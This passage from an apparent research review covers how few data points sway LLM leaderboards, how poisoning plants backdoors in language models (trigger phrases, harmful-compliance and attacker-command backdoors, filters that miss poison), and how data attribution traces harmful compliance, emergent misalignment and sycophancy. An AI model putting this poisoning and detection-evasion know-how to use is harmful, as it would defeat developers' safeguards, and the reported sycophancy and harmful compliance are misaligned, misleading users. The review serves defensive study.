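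These failures also occur in real data. In a dataset of 65,539 measurements of gene activity in mouse brains, deleting 172 points changed the slope from 0.536 to −0.003. The additive methods could not reverse the slope's sign even with 656 deletions, but the greedy methods could. In a sample of 340 house sales, three homes with pools determined whether a larger pool appeared to raise or lower the price. Only the greedy methods and some slower, specialised ones found those three homes.

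The greedy method with exact single-point effects passed all of these tests. It took 76 seconds on a simulated dataset of 75,000 points and 50 variables, compared with 0.03 seconds for the method of Broderick and colleagues. The greedy method can still fail on datasets built to defeat it, though Huang and colleagues found no realistic example. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) presents a newer search method that handles millions of data points and usually spends most of its running time on the original fit.

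Failing to find a few examples whose removal reverses a conclusion is much weaker evidence than finding them, because each refit tests only the set that was removed. Proving that a result is robust requires a guarantee that no set below a certain size would reverse it if removed. Algorithms that provide such guarantees exist for linear regression.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Leaderboards for language models are well suited to this kind of test because they rest on a simple statistical model that is quick to refit. On Chatbot Arena, users submit a prompt, read answers from two models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The Bradley–Terry model then gives each language model i a score θ_i, chosen to fit the votes as closely as possible:

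probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

This is a form of logistic regression, so each vote has an influence score for the gap between any two models.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared the top-ranked model with its rivals, starting with the closest. For each pair, they deleted the votes that did most to keep the top model ahead and refitted the scores. They tested several leaderboards, some with votes from people and others with votes from language models acting as judges.

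| Leaderboard | Judges | Total votes | Deletions that changed the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 (0.2%) |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 (0.2%) |
| MT-bench | Language models | 2,400 | 40 (1.7%) |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) |

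Deleting two votes from Chatbot Arena made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model. One user wanted help packaging Python code, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects for a CV. When asked to compare the answers, GPT-5.1 judged that in both cases most users would clearly have preferred the GPT-4 answer. In *Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (MIT News, 2026), Broderick, who also worked on this study, suggests that the voters may have misclicked or not been paying attention.

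However, these two votes are not uniquely responsible for the ranking. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't use the text of the prompts or answers, so any other vote in which the same version lost to the same opponent would have had the same influence. Reading the deleted votes can reveal errors, but it can't show that those errors, rather than other votes, determined which model came first.

The top two models were also nearly tied. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials. On the other leaderboards, random deletions of that size never changed the leader, though carefully chosen deletions could. The near-tie only partly explains Chatbot Arena's fragility, because even after the researchers removed every vote involving the models in second to fifth place, deleting 63 votes was enough to change the leader.

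Accounting for confidence intervals only partly reduced this fragility. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking in which models share a place if their intervals overlap. Changing which models shared first place took 29 deletions on Chatbot Arena and 160 on Webdev Arena. On Search Arena it took only 25, fewer than were needed to change the leader by score.

Huang and colleagues attribute MT-bench's greater robustness to its 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the gaps between them are probably larger than on a crowded leaderboard. A ranking can be fragile wherever the best competitors are close, even if the individual judgements are good. For example, deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

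A leaderboard's order can be more stable when the statistical model changes than when votes are deleted. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.8 million Arena votes and found that the Bradley–Terry model is inaccurate for contests between closely related models. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as it predicts, yet correcting for this barely changed the order. This test kept all the votes, so it does not contradict the deletion results. More votes would not remove the fragility if the gap at the top stayed equally small. At the same share of deletions as in the smaller dataset, removing about 63 of the 1.8 million votes would be enough to change which model ranks first.

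### Testing fine-tuned models

Developers also use the Bradley–Terry model to train reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers during fine-tuning. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who was not involved in the leaderboard study, told MIT News that seeing how few preferences could change a fine-tuned model might lead to more thoughtful data collection. The leaderboard results don't show that two preferences would be enough to do this, because a tiny shift in scores that changes which model ranks first might not visibly affect a fine-tuned model's behaviour if it occurred in a reward model.

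Fragility is also harder to confirm in a fine-tuned model, because training runs vary by chance, whereas refitting a leaderboard to the same votes always gives the same scores. Suppose a model's test score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so chance could easily explain a 1.5-point drop in a model trained without the suspected examples. With ten runs on the full data and ten on the reduced data, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.45 points. A 1.5-point gap would then be strong evidence that removing the examples mattered.

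Rosser and Lee's deletions may have failed because most of the habits they studied were robust. But their method scored documents one at a time, so it could have missed a group of documents that mask one another, as the additive methods did in regression.

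## Poisoning: how few malicious examples are enough

In poisoning, an attacker adds examples to the training data to change the trained model. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a rare phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. A large dataset offers more protection if the attacker must poison a fixed share of it than if a fixed number of examples is enough.

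### A count instead of a percentage

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker poisoning pretraining data controlled the same percentage of it, such as 0.1 percent, whatever the size of the model. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption they would be harder to attack. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 percent is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

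Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained three models per combination, 72 in all. The backdoor was harmless and made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

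The measure of success was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high for gibberish because its tokens are hard to predict. If adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably degraded. With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 or 500 it succeeded at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

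Since the larger models also had more data, this comparison can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of data. Larger models learn more from each example, which might have offset the extra clean text. But the count also held for the two smaller models when the researchers kept the model the same and varied the amount of data fourfold.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They also planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo that switched its answers to German, which reached an 80 percent success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

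The number of poisoned examples needed is not quite constant across dataset sizes. Under the formula the researchers fitted to the Llama results, a dataset a hundred times larger requires about a tenth more poisoned examples for the same 80 percent success rate. The number also depends on the training settings and the target behaviour. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found in 161 fine-tuning runs that backdoor success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750.

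The 250 documents are enough to add one behaviour to everything else the model learns. They are also necessary as a group, because nothing else in the data produces that behaviour, though they are a negligible part of the training run.

### Why the count can stay the same

A likely explanation is that clean data almost never contains the trigger, so little in it works against the backdoor. A simple classifier shows the idea. Suppose one of its features, x, is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight on that feature. The gradient for w is the example's error times x, which is zero for every clean example. If there are n poisoned examples and the classifier trains on each once, in batches of size B with step size η, then

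total change in w = (η / B) × (sum of y − p over the n poisoned examples)

where y − p is how far the predicted probability falls short of the attacker's label. The size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula. More clean data means more steps, but the extra steps leave w unchanged. The errors on the poisoned examples also stay large until the model has learned the backdoor, because no other data reduces them.

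In a real network, the trigger shares parameters with other text, so clean training can still disturb the backdoor.

Clean data counteracts poisoning much more strongly when the attacker targets something the data already teaches. Suppose a million clean examples contain the correct answer to a question and 250 poisoned ones contain the same false answer. The two groups' gradients oppose each other, and cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probability for the false answer equals that answer's share of the examples, about 0.025 percent. To raise that probability to 50 percent, the attacker would need a million false examples, or two million if the clean data doubled.

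In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the share of false statements. When 10 percent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. When half were false, they gave it 27 to 33 percent of the time, and when 90 percent were false, over 55 percent of the time. Overwriting known facts evidently took a lot of false data. However, the total amount of training stayed the same, so the number of false statements rose with their share, and the experiment can't show whether the number or the share mattered.

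A model's general quality also seems to depend on the share of its data that is bad. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the poisoned share. A small share should do little damage because the slope of the clean loss is zero at its minimum. If poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to its share ε, the loss rises only in proportion to ε². The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare, extreme examples in the data. Under any such power law, though, diluting the poison with clean data reduces the damage.

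Souly and colleagues showed that the count stays nearly constant but did not test this explanation. One could test it directly by adding the trigger to varying numbers of clean documents and checking whether the backdoor then required more poisoned documents.

Another explanation is that neural networks develop new internal features during training. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a classifier that can't learn features with one that can, in a model simple enough to solve exactly. When the poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of 10,000, the trigger had to be 100 times stronger without feature learning but only 10 times stronger with it. Feature learning thus makes small shares of poison much more effective. But the share still matters in this theory, so feature learning alone doesn't explain why the number of poisoned examples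 needed would stay constant.

### Clean data can strengthen weak poison

In the simple classifier, clean data has no effect on the backdoor. In practice, it can make a backdoor stronger, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 poisoned examples that weakly linked a certain name to answering in German. After training on these alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, without the name, the model answered in German for 72 percent of prompts with the name and none without it. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

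They found the same pattern with three other behaviours. The table shows how often each appeared when the trigger was present.

| Behaviour | Poison alone | With similar clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Classifying other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the third experiment every training set had 970 examples, so the mixture contained only about 194 poisoned ones. The model gave more misaligned answers after training on a fifth as much poison. (Without any fine-tuning, it gave them 4.3 percent of the time.)

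Clarke and colleagues think that clean data helps the model associate the behaviour with the trigger rather than the task. The task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the model could learn either association. Without clean data, it tends to associate the behaviour with the task, which makes up more of the input and so requires a smaller change to the parameters. An ordinary chat prompt contains the trigger but not the task, so the behaviour doesn't appear. Clean examples show the task without the behaviour, which makes the trigger the better predictor.

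They express this in a small regression model, in which the fraction of the behaviour that appears with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q × m))

Here n is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the clean examples' task is to the poisoned ones', from 0 to 1. The constant a describes how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task, and c describes the same for the trigger. The researchers' illustrative values are a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 closely matched clean examples, and 0.76 with 100,000. Unrelated clean data leaves it at 0.03. With 100 poisoned examples, L can't exceed about 0.06, however much clean data there is.

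The experiments match the model on these points. The German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean examples, and in all nine settings in which the researchers removed the names from the data. However, the formula can't explain why 50,000 poisoned examples were enough for another model without any clean data.

Developers can't assume that dilution protects a model. More clean data made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and it strengthened the backdoor in the experiments described above. Dilution sometimes helps, though. Clarke and colleagues cite one study in which poisoning failed when poisoned examples made up less than about 5 percent of the preference data, and another in which replacing a quarter of the poisoned examples with clean data nearly eliminated their effect.

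These results also make suspicious data harder to test. A developer who trained a model on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone would have found nothing wrong, because the examples created the backdoor only when combined with other data. So far, the evidence comes from fine-tuning two small language models and from a simple image classifier.

### What the experiments leave open

The pretraining experiments used harmless behaviours that are easy to measure, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

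A backdoor must also survive later training. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened their backdoor, and that training directly against the behaviour weakened it faster. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 examples of German questions answered in English greatly weakened the backdoor that switched answers to German, even though the examples did not include the trigger.

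In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, a harmful backdoor survived a full sequence of clean SFT, DPO and GRPO. The researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of a 100-billion-token dataset and used it to train models that operate a computer through typed commands. They gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt included the attacker's command. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the success rate was 13.1 percent for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 percent for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent for the one with 4 billion. With the other kind, it was only 10.5 percent for the largest model.

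Counting the best of 32 attempts produces high success rates. If each attempt had an independent 8 percent chance of success, 93 percent of prompts would count as successes. Still, one harmful command may do damage. The largest model retained some of the backdoor even when the poison was 0.0005 percent of the data, or about 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But all three models trained on the same amount of text, so these results don't show whether the amount of poison or its share of the data mattered.

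Larger models don't always retain more of the poison's effect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted preferences for one company over another in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the tokens shifted the preference by about 20 percentage points at every size. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. These preferences had no trigger, so training on ordinary chat data may have counteracted them more than it would a backdoor, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

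Attackers also have to get their text into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated their chance of doing so by adding text to web pages they don't control. About 3.4 percent of pages had a place for such text, 71.9 percent of the additions survived text extraction, and 5.5 percent of those survived filtering. The overall chance was about 0.13 percent, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. The researchers consider this feasible with automation. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited more by access to the data than by the number of examples they needed.

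### Keeping poison out of the data

If the attacker needs a fixed number of documents, a filter must leave fewer than that to be useful. Suppose 1,000 poisoned documents reach the filter, 250 are enough for a backdoor and 100 are not. Removing half leaves 500, which is still enough. The filter would have to remove 90 percent to get down to 100, the number that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

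Standard data cleaning isn't designed to catch planted text. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, removing duplicate documents did not change how much of it survived. The other filters removed 94.5 percent of the pages with planted text, but also 92.8 percent of similar pages without it, so they barely distinguished between the two.

Provenance filtering is based on where a document came from. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that anyone can add text to, but they did not test this. The method can catch poison that looks normal, but only if it comes from sources the developer distrusts, and it also discards harmless text from those sources.

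### Looking for examples that stand out

Other filters do rely on poisoned examples differing from clean ones. One kind records the gradient or internal activations that each example produces, finds the direction in which these vary most, and removes the examples farthest along it. Poisoned examples may group together along that direction because they share a trigger.

A very small group of poisoned examples is hard to detect from variance because it adds little to the total. If a fraction f of the examples lies at a distance d from the rest, it adds f × (1 − f) × d² to the variance in that direction. Suppose the clean data has a variance of 1 and the poison lies ten standard deviations away. If 5 percent of the examples are poisoned, the added variance is 4.75, which is easy to see. At 0.00016 percent, the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model, the added variance is only 0.00016.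 A filter that looks for the direction of greatest variance would probably miss the poison, even though every poisoned example is an extreme outlier.

A filter can also use the training loss, since models often learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that most examples with a low loss were poisoned, but some clean examples had a similar loss, so no fixed threshold separated the two. *RPP* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee of detection, but only for triggers above a certain size. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones, and most of the filters detected none of the poisoned examples.

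### Limiting what each example can do

A defence during training can limit the damage from poison without detecting it. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods that act at this stage. One approach is to divide the data into k parts, using a fixed rule that looks at one example at a time, and train a separate model on each part. The models then vote on every answer. An added example can affect only one part, and so only one vote. If the winning answer leads by g votes, fewer than g/2 poisoned examples can't change the result.

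This guarantee holds even if the poisoned documents look ordinary, but it requires splitting the training data among many models. To withstand any 250 poisoned documents, the developer would need at least 501 models, all in agreement. Each would train on about 520 million of the 260 billion tokens, far too few for a capable language model. Voting is also harder to apply to free text than to a choice between fixed labels.

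Splitting the data into fewer parts might protect better in practice than the guarantee suggests. With ten parts, the vote is guaranteed to withstand only four poisoned documents. But 250 poisoned documents spread at random would put only about 25 in each part, and even 100 were too few for the models that Souly and colleagues trained. If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, the attacker would need more of them if the data were split. This is an inference from their results, and they didn't test it.

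### Testing the finished model for triggers

A developer can also look for the backdoor in the trained model, where its effect has to stand out but the poisoned examples don't. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender knows which harmful behaviour to look for but has no access to the training data. The simplest method, which worked best, was to add each of about 24,000 candidate strings to a set of prompts and rank the strings by how often the harmful behaviour followed. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective.

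However, the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates. A defender wouldn't know it, and even trying every ordered pair of 24,000 tokens would mean checking 576 million candidates. Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger. Instead, they found strings that made the model misbehave whether or not it had a backdoor. No method reliably found every backdoor.

Defending against a backdoor is easier with examples of it in action. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) compared the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed with the number of labelled inputs a defender needed to learn the trigger, for triggers that required up to ten strings to appear together. On a scale where each step was roughly threefold, the defender needed either the same number as the attacker or one step more. The labels had to show correctly which inputs activated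 the backdoor, so this method can't help a defender who hasn't yet seen it activate.

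## Oversight: tracing a behaviour to the training data behind it

When a model behaves badly, its developer can train it further to suppress the behaviour, or find the data that taught it and train again without that data. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, give a reason to change the data. Cheap fine-tuning can often bring back a behaviour that safety training has suppressed, while data filtering holds up better against such tampering. The case for using data attribution to do this goes as follows:

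1. A small set of training examples causes the behaviour.
2. An attribution method can rank the training data so that these examples come near the top.
3. People who read the top examples can recognise what is wrong with them.
4. So the developer can remove or relabel those examples, train again, and get a model without the behaviour.

This works only if the examples are necessary for the behaviour, not merely sufficient. Otherwise even a perfect ranking would not help.

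Overseers usually start with fine-tuning data, which is far smaller than pretraining data and can have a large effect on behaviour. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), researchers trained two pretrained Gemini models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. On a range of safety tests, these models behaved much like the released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families.

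### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

The clearest success so far involved a fault that nobody had planted. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, which refused harmful requests after SFT but, after DPO, complied with many that came with a formatting instruction. For example, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but when the prompt also set a 50-word limit, it complied in 95 of 100 attempts.

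To find the preference pairs responsible, the researchers used the model's activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. Let a(response) stand for the activations at one layer when the SFT model reads a prompt and a response, averaged over tokens. For a prompt on which the two versions of the model behave differently,

behaviour vector = a(response after DPO) − a(response before DPO)

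The researchers averaged this vector over 150 harmful prompts with format instructions. For each preference pair in the DPO data, they then computed

pair vector = a(preferred response) − a(rejected response)

and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between the two vectors. DPO pushes the model from the rejected response towards the preferred one, so if this push points the same way as the change in behaviour, the pair probably contributed to the change. The scores ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. As a check, the researchers added the behaviour vector to the SFT model's activations while it was answering. It then complied with many more harmful requests that had format instructions, but hardly any more of those without.

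In each of the five top-ranked pairs, the prompt was a request for something crude, explicit or insulting, the preferred response fulfilled it, and the rejected response was a refusal. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the preferred response was the refusal. Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data in three ways and repeated the DPO stage.

| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs | Reduction in harmful responses |
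|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

Reading 30,000 pairs, only 8 percent of the data, would take one person 500 hours at a minute each. An overseer would not have to read them all, since the first five already suggest what is wrong. But fixing the problem required changing a large group of pairs, and removing them still left more than a third of the behaviour. As side effects, swapping slightly lowered the model's maths scores, and both removing and swapping made it refuse slightly more harmless requests.

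Once the behaviour vector was ready, ranking the whole dataset with it cost about $30, compared with $320 for a version of LESS and $500 for a language model that scored each response for toxicity. The activation-based ranking worked best when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two did better when they removed the smallest number.

### From test answers to concepts

*Concept Influence* derives gradient-free scores from influence functions. An ordinary influence function measures a training example's effect on one whole test answer, including parts unrelated to the behaviour. For example, one test answer encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and privacy, and the themes that ranked highest for it included legal terms and tax relief.

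The proposed method instead measures the effect on a concept, such as "evil", which a direction v in the model's activations represents. Let f(x) = v · a(x) be the strength of the concept on a test input x. If a training example z gets a little extra weight ε, the concept's strength changes by about

−ε × ∇f(x) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the earlier influence formula with f in place of the test loss, and it takes just as long to compute. Leaving out the curvature H and the details of how activations depend on the parameters reduces it to roughly

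v · (a(training response) − a(the model's own response))

A training response scores high if it expresses the concept more strongly than the response the model would have written anyway. (Xiao and Aranguri's score for preference pairs is similar, but uses the rejected response instead of the model's own.) The simplest version also drops the model's own response. For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, the version that compares the two responses took 142, and the simplest version took 57.

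The researchers tested these methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad examples from a narrow subject, such as medicine, makes it behave badly in general. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced the misbehaviour in every case, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. With insecure code, the model's "evil" score was about 1 percent after training on the full dataset and about 10 percent after training on a highly ranked subset.

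Half of each dataset was harmless by design, so this may not be a case of a few examples dominating. A well-chosen tenth could contain only bad examples, and training on it might give a higher score even if every bad example did equal harm. The shortcuts were also less reliable when the training data didn't resemble the behaviour. For example, the simplest one sometimes failed to find the harmful examples among maths solutions with mistakes.

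Fine-tuning a model on real conversations, 2 to 3 percent of them toxic, raised its chat score from 38 to 67 but also its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent of the data that the simplest method ranked safest gave the same chat score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The lower "evil" score may be partly due to training on less data, because the harm grew with the amount of data.

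### Bad examples that can replace one another

One can test whether some bad examples matter more than others by leaving out the harmless half. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, ranked these by their influence on misalignment, and trained 12 models on each filtered dataset.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
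|---|---|
| All examples | about 45% |
| Without a random 20% | about 45% |
| Without the most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Without the least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Some examples clearly mattered more than others, and the ranking was informative. Training on a well-chosen 5 percent of the data produced a misalignment rate of 60 percent, while another selection of the same size produced only 20 percent. A small part of the data was enough to cause misalignment, since a random 5 percent, about 295 examples, produced slightly more of it than the whole dataset did. But even the most influential fifth was hardly necessary, because nearly nine tenths of the misalignment remained after the researchers removed those 1,180 examples.

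The ranking also depended on the model. Influence scores from one model still helped to filter data for another, but less than the second model's own scores did. An overseer who computes scores on a small model to save compute should therefore expect them to work less well for a large one.

The obvious remedy for a dataset like this is to delete all of it, and someone only has to recognise it as bad advice to do that. Attribution would be more useful for a mixture of data where nobody knows what to look for.

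### Ordinary habits that survive filtering

Rosser and Lee tried filtering on a mixture of this kind. They fine-tuned the midtrained version of Olmo 3 7B on 25,000 examples from its own SFT data and picked seven habits that changed after fine-tuning, including using bold text, leaning politically liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the examples with several methods, including EK-FAC and a language model that read every document. Whether they removed the top 10 percent or the top quarter, only refusal clearly fell more than it did when they removed examples at random.

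The phrase about feelings is the most puzzling case. Only 50 of the 25,000 documents (about 0.2 percent) contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings". Yet removing the 2,500 documents that ranked highest for this habit did not make the model use the phrase less often.

Poor rankings might explain these failures. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that repetition and distracting statements make attribution less accurate, because standard methods average over a whole document when the evidence is in only a few tokens. Focusing on those tokens raised recall of relevant documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) found that much of the apparent signal came from confounds such as gradient size.

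Rosser and Lee therefore tested their methods on data where they already knew which examples caused the behaviour. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats, used each method to pick 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained after each removal.

| How they chose what to remove | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
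| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations during fine-tuning | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Most of the methods clearly beat random removal, but EK-FAC barely did. It removed more bad examples than the activation-shift method but reduced misalignment much less, so it may have missed the ones that mattered most. This test was easier than the real task, though. The bad examples all came from one source with an obvious theme and made up half the data, so the judge only had to recognise bad financial advice. The documents that might give a model a liberal lean have no comparable theme.

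A more likely explanation is that most of the habits did not depend on particular examples. When the researchers fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, the habits still appeared, except that bold text and validating feelings were weaker and refusal did not increase. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned in midtraining to act as an assistant, with most of these habits included, and that almost any chat data brings out this behaviour. Consistent with this, just starting the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay," moved its behaviour towards the fine-tuned model's, and for some habits closed the whole gap.

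They also repeated the experiment for two habits, this time starting from the model as it was before midtraining. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, but less well than they expected. Earlier training therefore doesn't seem to explain everything, and some of the habits may come from faint signals throughout the fine-tuning data.

Refusal is the one behaviour that fits the original argument. It came back when the researchers supplemented the coding data with the 25 percent of documents that ranked highest for refusal.

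### Objections and a partial replication

Readers of Rosser and Lee's post questioned how far the result generalizes. One called the post's title somewhat misleading, and the reply conceded that the work does not cover filtering pretraining data. Another pointed out that Olmo's midtraining data resembles its SFT data, so midtraining may have included documents much like the ones removed.

A third reader partly replicated the experiment on bold text. Rosser and Lee had removed the asterisks that mark bold text from training documents, and the model used bold as often as before. The reader, working with Claude, reported that removing the asterisks did reduce bold text when done on the right data rather than only on the coding problems. The reader also found that the model used bold in 69 percent of answers before any fine-tuning, compared with 29 percent in the original experiment. The fine-tuning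 data would then account for much less of the habit. The replication was quick, and the reader warned that it might contain subtle errors.

The fine-tuned model was also a poor assistant. In Rosser and Lee's own test, it gave a usable, in-role answer 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the released Olmo 3. Some apparent changes in habits may therefore reflect how often the model behaved like an assistant at all. In one run, filtering seemed to stop the model from citing ethical theories, but that model had hardly changed from its midtrained state in other ways either.

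### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

These weaknesses don't apply to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of the full Olmo 3 pipeline. Blank, Ying and colleagues gave the model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then pushed back with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time after SFT and 32 percent of the time after DPO.

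Blank and colleagues searched the DPO data for examples that could have taught the sycophancy and found none. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those, the user asked for an update and both responses provided it. In general, the preferred responses endorsed the user's stance slightly less often than the rejected ones, at about 5.9 percent compared with 6.4 percent. They then ranked the pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method, but removing as many as 60,000 did little to reduce the sycophancy.

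They instead traced most of the increase to two models that had written the responses in nearly half of the pairs. For 125,000 of the pairs, Olmo's developers had taken every preferred response from Qwen3-32B and every rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, so that the student would learn from the difference in quality. But the larger model was also 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in when a user pushed back.

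The form of the DPO objective suggests how this difference could reach the student. DPO treats the following quantity as the reward for a response y:

β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen copy of its starting point, and β is a constant. If a model C writes all the preferred responses and a model R writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

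log(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

This value is high for any response that C is more likely to write than R is. Training therefore pushes the student towards C and away from R wherever the two differ, even if no single pair shows the difference clearly.

A slightly biased coin illustrates how such a weak signal can add up. If a coin lands heads 51 percent of the time, no single toss reveals the bias. Over 125,000 tosses, however, the coin is expected to land heads 1,250 more times than a fair coin would, a surplus of about seven standard deviations. A random half of the tosses would still be expected to show a surplus of about five standard deviations.

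To test the explanation, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more students with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the students' rates. Reversing the labels on the original pairs, so that the small model's responses became the preferred ones, produced a student that switched to a wrong answer 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent under the original labels. SFT on the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, which suggests that the contrast between the teachers matters more than either teacher's responses alone.

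Reaching the full level of sycophancy took about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs, so more than 70 percent of the data was unnecessary, but a small subset was not enough. Training on the 25,000 pairs expected to favour sycophancy most raised it by less than 3 percentage points more than training on random pairs. If all 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen models had equal weight, the effective number of examples would be 125,000, and no ranking could reduce them to a list short enough to read.

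### Sycophancy before preference training

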